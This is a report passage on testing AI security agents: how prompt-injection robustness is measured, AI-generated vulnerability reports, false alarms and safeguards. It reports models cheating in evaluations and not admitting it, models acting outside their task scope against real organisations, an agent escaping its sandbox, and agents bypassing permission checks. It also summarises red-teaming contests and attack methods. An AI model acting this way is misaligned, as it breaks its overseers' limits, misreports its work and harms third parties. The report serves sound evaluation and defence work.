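Reliability reports should also include the agent's effort, partly because time limits can hide it. Claude Mythos solved 157 ExploitGym tasks with two hours per task and 204 with six. An adversary who only slows an agent down will therefore cause failures under a tight limit that a generous one would prevent. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, recommends that tests of defences report the drop in attack success together with the defence's side effects, such as lower success on clean tasks, false stops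 and delay.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and contests

The choice of attacker limits the conclusions a test can support.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | Whether a system resists those attacks, and whether a new version does better than the old one | Resistance to attacks outside the set |
| Adaptive attacks | Whether a particular attacker with a particular budget can break the system | What a stronger or luckier attacker could do |
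| Open contest | Which weaknesses many people with different ideas can find | How often real attacks will succeed |

Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, which makes them useful for catching a model update that has made things worse, but withstanding them is poor evidence that a defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that tried to keep the model focused on the user's request, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

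Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken but not how much it would cost a criminal to break them. They also used different tests for different defences and warn against ranking them.

An adaptive test can also be too easy. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker the researchers could find had very low success rates even against the previous generation of models. But the paper's own strongest attackers still succeeded against the most robust models, and all the targets became much easier to break as the attacker became more capable. A claim that a system withstood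 an adaptive attack is therefore incomplete unless it names the attacker. It also helps to test the same attacker on an undefended system first, because if it fails there, its failure against the defended system is uninformative.

### The large contest

The largest of these tests is a contest that CAISI and its partners analysed. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding work such as reviewing changes or fixing bugs. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models.

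Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus and in all 37 for Gemini. The final results exclude the four scenarios from a trial round. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that these differences didn't consistently match differences in capability. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

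Attacks that beat robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. To limit misuse, the organisers published only 95 of the contest's attacks, all of which had beaten Qwen and failed on every commercial model the organisers tested. A company that tests one of those commercial models with the public set should therefore expect a success rate near zero, however vulnerable the model is to other attacks.

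The results also depend on who entered. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, the contest might have missed one of the most general weaknesses it found.

The contest's success rates are not forecasts, because participants spread their effort unevenly and most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead. The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had apparently not run out of ideas when the contest ended.

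### How many attempts?

An attack success rate is incomplete without the number of attempts the attacker made. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic on a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model (all 2026) | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Expected within 15 if attempts were independent |
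|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Given the same number of attempts, attackers succeed at least ten times as often against Sol as against Opus 5. Comparing the 15-attempt figure for Opus 5 with the single-attempt figure for Sol would make the two models look almost equally robust. The formula can't correct for the difference in attempts, because its estimate of Sol's 15-attempt rate is nearly twice the true rate. Testers have to measure the rate at each number of attempts that matters to them, and say whether the attacker repeated one text, tried unrelated ones or learned from each failure.

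Success per attempt can also fall without any improvement in the model. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, deliberately explores many unpromising ideas, which lowers the average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. For cyber misuse and indirect prompt injection, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

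Even how models rank against each other can depend on the attacks used. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, Sol was the most vulnerable of the three GPT-5.6 models, at 3.77%, and the small model Luna was the least, at 2.94%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, with 15 attempts, the order was reversed, with Sol at 20.0% and Luna at 43.9%.

The setting can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

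### What a few runs can show

Agents are expensive to run, so many studies use ten runs or fewer per condition. If each run independently fails with probability $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the value of $f$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten runs this gives 26%.

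| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a system is 99.9% reliable, the lower end of the Princeton group's bar for unsupervised work, would therefore take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Real tests usually fall far short of that. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents will face, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2.3%.

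Comparing two conditions takes even more data. If an agent succeeds in all ten runs without an attack, it would have to fail at least five of ten runs under attack for the difference to be significant on a standard test (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level). A study with ten runs per condition can therefore easily miss an attack that makes the agent fail three runs in ten.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. If an agent handles ten scenarios 100 times each without a failure, the tester has good evidence about those ten scenarios. But because only ten were tested, up to 26% of similar scenarios could still contain a weakness that causes a failure every time.

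None of these limits covers an opponent who searches for failures, because they hold only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, in the same proportions. An adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 always fools the system. A test of 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of finding no failures, which would correctly put the average failure rate below 0.3%. But an opponent who tries 10,000 inputs has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke failed in this way. Testing them with thousands more fixed attacks would have made the estimate of 1% more precise, but no closer to 95%.

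Testers can estimate an upper limit on a particular attacker's success rate by treating each complete search as one trial. If an adaptive attacker starts from scratch in 30 randomly chosen scenarios, with the same budget each time, and never succeeds, it would probably break fewer than 9.5% of similar scenarios. The individual attempts within a search can't be counted as separate trials, because later ones may build on earlier ones. A better attacker, or the same one with a larger budget, would need a new test.

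### Simulated models and changing versions

Simulations make it easy to collect thousands of runs, but they can badly mispredict how real models behave. In the log study by Pandey and Bhujang, the simulated analyst predicted a 92% success rate for blunt commands in classification, but the real rate was 0%.

The simulation was also inaccurate overall. Across the 16 conditions for each task, its predictions missed by an average of 30 percentage points for classification, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. Predicting that every attack would fail would have been more accurate on all three tasks, with average errors of about 13, 26 and 13 points. In one condition the simulation predicted 95% success and the real figure was 96%, so a researcher who had checked only that condition might have trusted the rest. Pandey and Bhujang recommend using such simulations to suggest hypotheses and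 debug software, and testing real models for evidence.

One version of a real model can also be a poor substitute for another. In *Chasing Shadows*, a paper at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Evertz, Risse and colleagues tried to make models reveal a secret they had been told to keep. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. Both versions are very old, but developers still update models without changing their names, so a test report should give the exact version and the date.

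### Leaked answers

A model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the answers. Evertz and colleagues measured this effect by adding part of a test set to the training data of a small code model. Adding 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score for vulnerability detection by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it further.

They then looked for signs of real leaks in seven commercial and open models. They gave the models the first half of each of 100 programmers' notes and 100 functions from a well-known vulnerability collection, and no model could complete any of them, even approximately. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model could learn which functions are vulnerable without memorising their text.

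Testing on newer material gives better protection against memorisation. SCONE-Bench, another benchmark that Yan describes, contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that thieves had already exploited. It separates out the contracts exploited after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 broke into 13 of 20 such contracts, so memorised reports can't explain all its success. With so few contracts, though, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

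Leaked solutions can also distort a comparison between clean and attacked runs. A model that has memorized the solution to a puzzle is unlikely to follow a false lead, so it will look more resistant to deception than it would on an unfamiliar network. New tasks, such as the unpublished puzzles in the AgentLSD study, avoid this problem.

### Cheating during the test

Models sometimes get an answer in ways the test was supposed to rule out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't targets and probed the grading software.

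Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are rates of attempted cheating, and many of the attempts may have failed. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI to find the cheating and it may have missed some.

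Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts behind its published results and know of no successful cheating in them. That removes some of the doubt about AISI's time horizons and range scores, although the staff may have missed some cheating.

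One of AISI's tests was accidentally impossible to solve. A model kept trying to cheat on it until it set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems. A deliberately impossible task might be a useful control, since any "success" on it must be a cheat or a grading error.

Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what an agent can do. But it also lets the agent look up answers and reach systems that belong to other people. AISI allowed internet access in a July 2026 evaluation, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

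### Common mistakes in published research

Evertz and colleagues also reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The table counts papers where a pitfall was present, partly present or likely.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
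| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Test answers possibly in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions extended to models nobody tested | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs cut short to fit the model | 24 | 10 |
| One fixed or inadequate prompt | 23 | 5 |
| Model may rely on irrelevant features | 22 | 2 |
| Unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels written by a model | 15 | 9 |
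| Training on text that models had written | at least 10 | 0 |

Papers on repairing and detecting vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls on average, and some pitfalls can badly damage a result. For example, eight of the 15 detection papers used models that could process only 512 tokens, but about half the vulnerable functions in three popular datasets were longer than that. The flaw might therefore lie outside the model's input. Current models can process far more text, so this problem has probably become rarer.

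The counts don't show how many of the papers reached wrong conclusions. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, especially when a developer won't disclose its training data, and the reviewers' initial judgments agreed only moderately. The list also omits the mistake that Nasr and colleagues exposed, so a paper could avoid all nine pitfalls and still report that a defence works after testing it only against attacks its designers already knew.

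## What do wrong outputs cost?

An error does harm only when somebody acts on it or fails to act because of it. A false alarm wastes the time of whoever checks it, and a missed threat gives an intruder more time. Bad patches and automatic responses can also do damage themselves.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Suppose a detector examines a million events in a day, and 20 of them belong to attacks. It flags 99% of the attack events and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That produces about 10,000 alerts, of which about 20 are real, so the detector's precision is about 0.2%. This is lower than in the earlier alert-sorting example because attacks are much rarer here.

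If $r$ is the share of events that belong to attacks, $d$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of harmless events that it flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,d}{r\,d+(1-r)\,f}$$

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate $f$ matters far more than the detection rate $d$. Raising $d$ from 99% to 100% would add one real alert every five days, while cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alerts every day.

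In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a system that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every attack record would have to flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve the 1-in-100,000 rate while catching at least half of the attack records, and expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms.

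False alarms can therefore cause missed threats. If a team has time to check only 500 of the 10,000 alerts and can't tell which are more urgent, it will find about one of the 20 attack events, or 5%, even though the detector flags 99% of them.

Each intrusion in Axelsson's example leaves ten records, and the team needs to notice only one, so a stricter detector can miss some records and still catch the intrusion. If it had an independent 50% chance of flagging each record, it would miss all ten in about one intrusion in a thousand. In practice, records of the same intrusion resemble each other, so a detector that misses one will often miss the rest.

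An AI alert sorter is meant to reduce the number of alerts people have to check. The Gemini models in Canale's simulated company removed about 90% of false alarms, but the same reduction here would still leave about 1,000 false alerts and at most 20 real ones.

### Bug reports to curl

Software maintainers have a similar problem with vulnerability reports. One unusually well-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, May 2026) that it has perhaps 30 billion installations.

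From April 2019, curl offered rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities, and it paid out over $100,000 for 87 reports. In earlier years more than 15% of submitted reports were correct, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were, largely because people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up.

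Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN reports that they soon stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. Ending the rewards probably drove some people away. Better models must also have helped, because the reports that still arrived were much more accurate.

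The number of reports then became the main problem. In May, curl received more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The project closed its reporting form for part of the summer, reopened it on 3 August, and postponed a release by two weeks, according to daniel.haxx.se (2026). By late October, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. Stenberg says each takes hours to days to assess. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours of work.

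The table shows how many reports curl confirmed as vulnerabilities in four batches from 2026. The figures come, in order, from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Batch | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One week's submissions, mostly AI-assisted (April) | 7 | 1 (14%) |
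| Scan with Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Review by the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI models (June) | 22 | 1 (5%) within about a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner (November) | 45 | 5 (11%) |

These rates look little better than those of 2025, but the reports that don't identify vulnerabilities have changed. Of the 45 reports in November, 36 described real bugs that curl did not consider vulnerabilities because an attacker could not realistically use them to cause harm. Three described things that weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 91% identified a real bug, but only 11% identified a vulnerability.

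Part of the gap exists because curl has raised its standards to exclude flaws that are very unlikely to matter. Stenberg points out that human reporters have always struggled with this distinction. Still, 80% of the November reports were ordinary bugs, up from an average of about 43% earlier in the year.

curl can't simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because someone else can have them entered in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Since 26 October it has instead asked people to report all but the most serious ones in public, so that outsiders can help with the work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Some of the cost of the extra reports therefore falls on curl's users.

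### Checking costs more than scanning

Scanning code now costs very little compared with checking the findings. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from the vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, treat checking as part of the cost of finding a vulnerability. If a scan costs $C_G$ and produces $N$ reports, checking them costs $C_V$, and a share $\pi$ turn out to be real vulnerabilities, the cost of each one is

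$$\frac{C_G+C_V}{N\,\pi}$$

With Contrast's figures, this comes to $36 divided by $\pi$. If 5% of the reports are real vulnerabilities, each vulnerability costs about $720, and if 15% are, each costs $240. Making the scan free would save less than $2 in either case. The half-hour is an assumption, and the actual time depends on the report. Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess, so greater precision may save less than the formula implies.

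Severity ratings don't help maintainers decide what to check first if nearly every finding is rated urgent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In the curl batch, by contrast, the scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings low and the other medium.

### Real flaws that nobody has fixed

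Even a correct report can remain unresolved for months. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software, and it keeps a public ledger of some of the findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses the ledger as it stood on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the full breakdown.

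| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| **Total** | **7,349** |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. But Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or 12%. KIberblick explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. So 12% is the better estimate of the share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed.

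Even so, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. In May, the dashboard listed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws as patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). From then to November, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. The number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460, although the share with a patch doubled.

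Some of the reports that have not led to a patch are probably false, but nobody knows how many. External security firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid. Anthropic sent 63% of the reported findings to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic says these unreviewed findings may include false positives.

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. VulnCheck questions the 94.2% validity rate because the ledger has so many duplicates and because curl decided that so many findings weren't vulnerabilities, but neither objection shows that the rate is wrong under Anthropic's definition. By a similarly generous standard, 91% of the curl findings were valid. But a maintainer still has to read duplicates, so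 the 94.2% is a poor guide to how much useful work a batch of reports will bring.

The duplicates may also be a warning. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else, possibly an attacker, is to discover it. So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, though the catalogued flaws are the ones most likely to have a fix. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers.

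Anthropic's reviewers can't keep up with the number of candidate vulnerabilities. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. The resulting service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends reports to enrolled projects without having a human review them first. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

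### Two exercises inside the UK government

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine public bodies used AI to search the government's published code. The sessions produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding. The findings included critical weaknesses, all of which the departments have since fixed.

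The centre doesn't say how many AI reports people rejected, so the 407 can't give a precision rate. The 407 also include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected in other ways. In one team, six AI stages challenged each other's results before a person checked every line and dealt with the false positives. The £32 excludes that person's time. The centre concludes that agents produce findings far faster than people can validate them.

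AISI reached a similar conclusion in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which compares three methods in a two-week test on a copy of its own research platform. Asking a coding agent to review the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most findings rated high or critical. But an experienced engineer found that many of them were less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and others overlooked protections elsewhere in the code. This method ended up taking the most human time. AISI, too, does not report how many findings were confirmed.

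The other two methods let a model attack the platform, either on its own or with a researcher approving each action. With both methods, models found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. One model found it for less than £150. AISI says these methods gave more conclusive results, probably because an agent that reaches the data has shown that the flaw is exploitable, whereas after a code review an engineer still has to show that.

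### Missed threats

Missed threats are harder to count, because nobody receives a report about them. In AISI's exercise, for example, the basic commercial alerting product on its platform flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. An organisation with only the basic product might not have known that the agent was there.

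A scan that finds almost nothing can also make code seem safer than it is. Mythos Preview's scan of curl, which Stenberg described in May, found one minor vulnerability. By 12 June, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. A few weeks of new code are unlikely to have introduced them all, so the scan probably missed some. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl brought a release forward in October to fix a significant flaw, along with 21 less serious ones. daniel.haxx.se (2026) later listed the year's total as 81.

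Epoch AI suggests that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. If so, the scan showed the limits of the tools, since the code still had dozens of flaws.

Checking many false alarms may be worth the money because a missed intrusion can be very expensive. In the base-rate example, a team would check about 500 alerts for each real one. At Contrast's figure of $36 per alert, that is about $18,000, which is less than a serious break-in would cost many organisations. But checking all 10,000 alerts at half an hour each would take more than 600 people working full time, so the shortage is of staff rather than money, at least in the short run.

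### Patches that don't work

A bad patch can be worse than a false report, because a maintainer who trusts the patch changes working code. In curl's November batch, the fix proposed in the one completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with a version that had the reported vulnerability.

Other patches in the batch were nearly right, but more often the maintainers had to analyse the report and write the fix themselves. Two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the problems still had no fix. curl also receives many more code changes written partly by AI, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what they are submitting. The project now allows each contributor only two open changes at a time.

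A patch can also fix the reported case and leave a similar one unfixed. If a program crashes on a certain input, a patch that rejects only that input will pass a test that repeats it. Human programmers make the same mistake, but AI has made it more dangerous. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI tools to check them for omissions and related flaws, and attackers can do the same.

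A patch can also break the program it is meant to fix. In the 2025 matches that Balassone and colleagues ran between AI teams, more than half the teams that patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available, although the patch was not always the cause.

### Automatic responses to false alarms

False alarms do more damage when software acts on them without human approval. In a well-known example that predates language models, an April 2010 update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify a Windows system file as a virus. The software automatically removed or disabled the file on each affected machine, which left many office computers restarting repeatedly or cut off from the network.

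In the base-rate example, where the detector is less consistent, software that disconnected a computer or locked an account after every alert would act about 10,000 times a day, and 20 of those actions would be justified. A detector that met Axelsson's standard of 1 false alarm in 100,000 records would still cause ten unjustified interruptions a day.

Leftover alerts spoiled early trials by Prinos and Brush. On a working network, similar alerts could make protective software cut off employees' access. An attacker may also provoke such responses deliberately, or turn a defensive agent against its own user.

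### When an attacker's AI makes false claims

Wrong outputs also cause problems for attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

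An attacker can usually check an AI system's output more easily than a maintainer can, but on a monitored network, each attempt to use a password the system invented leaves a failed login in the logs.

Later tests still show the problem in weaker models, such as the small ones in Erdem's March 2026 experiment that often treated the job as finished too early. The problem no longer seems to hold the best models back much. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may have made false claims on AISI's Zero Energy network, but none stopped them from reaching the goal in any finished run. These models test ideas by experiment, which would expose many false assumptions before they did any harm.

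Epoch AI similarly attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives to its skill at writing working exploits, which lets it test whether a suspected flaw is real. That ability helps both attackers and defenders. Criminals who rely on cheap open models, including some the NCSC has observed, probably still lose time to false claims.

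## Which safeguards make the results more dependable?

Much of the harm from a wrong report is the time someone spends disproving it, so one of the easiest safeguards is to have a computer check reports first.

### Requiring a working demonstration

A team can require every vulnerability report to include an input or script that triggers the flaw, and can run it automatically before anyone reads the report. A written account of a crash is not enough because it can be invented, as the debugging session sent to curl was.

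Contrast Security's example of a scan with 3,560 findings gives an idea of the savings. Suppose 10% of the findings are real, the AI can write a working demonstration for 60% of the real ones, and 1% of the false ones pass the filter with a misleading demonstration. People would then check about 246 reports, 87% of them real, at a cost of roughly $9,000 instead of $128,000. But the filter would also hold back 142 real flaws, so the team should put reports without a demonstration in a slower queue rather than delete them.

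The number of real vulnerabilities lost depends on the standard of proof. ExploitGym supplies a crashing input for each of its 898 vulnerabilities. A rule that accepts a crash as proof would keep all of them, but a rule that demands full control of the program would keep only the 157 that Claude Mythos exploited within two hours with protections off. However, the crash rule would also accept ordinary bugs that no attacker could realistically use, since those cause crashes too. A demonstration is more informative if it starts from something an outsider controls, such as a downloaded file.

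Accepting a reported flaw only if a demonstration of it works holds up well against contributors who put false comments in the code, since no comment can make a broken demonstration work. It doesn't help when planted text causes a model to report no flaws, because there is then no report to test. The same problem arises when an AI alert sorter closes an alert. Repeated scans with different models are more useful for catching missed flaws.

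### Adding a static analyser

A reassuring comment in the code can't change a static analyser's result, but an attacker can run the same analyser in private and rewrite the code until it raises no warning.

The studies of source code suggest giving a model the analyser's facts and warnings but being careful with the analyser's assurances that code is safe, because false assurances made some models miss more flaws.

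Using a model to dismiss an analyser's warnings is riskier. In Liu and Gao's verification test, deepseek-chat rejected 79% of false warnings but also 45% of true ones. If it did the same with 100 CodeQL warnings on C and C++ code, of which about 14 would be real, it would keep about 26, including 8 real ones. Precision would rise from 14% to 30%, but the team would miss about 6 of the 14 real flaws.

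### Limiting what the agent can do

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider doesn't have. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable, and that designers should rely mainly on conventional software that blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs.

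The small tests described earlier fit this advice. Santos-Grueiro's permission check stopped every unsafe proposal without blocking legitimate requests, but in Shah's test, telling Llama 3.3 70B not to carry out fixes didn't reliably stop it from running planted commands.

When test limits are loose, a model's actions can have effects outside the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise, and these affected real people and organisations. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it then did for all its cyber tests. AISI has since stopped doing so.

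Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found three incidents, Chan reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The two counts come from different tasks and different kinds of search, so their ratio means little. But the closed networks probably explain part of the gap, because an agent with no route to the internet can't attack anyone there.

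A closed network depends on people and software that can fail. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator that left the models with internet access. It also reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment by finding a previously unknown flaw in the software confining it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, describes Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks and, in fewer than 0.01% of cases, starting helper agents with the checks turned off. Permission checks therefore need to run where the agent can't change them.

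Limiting an agent's authority slows work down, because somebody has to approve whatever the agent can't do alone. Such limits also can't stop an intruder who only wants an alert closed, unless they restrict which alerts the sorter may close. Canale's system had a rule of this kind, which sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts.

The Princeton group's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* calls undo mechanisms especially critical where no human checks an agent's work. Some actions are easier to reverse than others. A team can reopen a closed alert if it keeps the record, but it may not be able to recover the contents of a machine that an agent has wiped.

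David C also recommends recording the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones. Responding to those early attempts makes it riskier for the attacker to try again.

### Human review

The Princeton group distinguishes agents whose output a person approves from agents that act unattended. It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own if it fails unpredictably on the other 10%. The benefit of human approval depends on how many failures the person notices. A reviewer who catches four errors in five reduces the failure rate from 10% to 2%, while one who approves everything leaves it at 10% and adds delay.

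In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it failed to announce and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the aid monitored better. These results give reason for concern about security analysts who rely on AI, although analysts may have more training and time, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

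Expert reviewers catch AI errors in some settings. The maintainers of curl caught a harmful patch, and an engineer at AISI caught exaggerated findings. These reviewers knew the code and were examining individual claims, so their success is weak evidence about whether an analyst would catch an error while approving an agent's hundredth command of the day. The Princeton group thinks human-agent collaboration on multi-step tasks is badly under-measured.

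Reviewers also tend to see only what the AI passes on, so they catch its false alarms more easily than its misses. If the sorter in the earlier example receives 10,000 alerts every day, it wrongly closes an alert about a real intrusion roughly every two days. An analyst who rechecks 200 randomly chosen closed alerts each day would find a missed intrusion about once every three months, even without making any mistakes.

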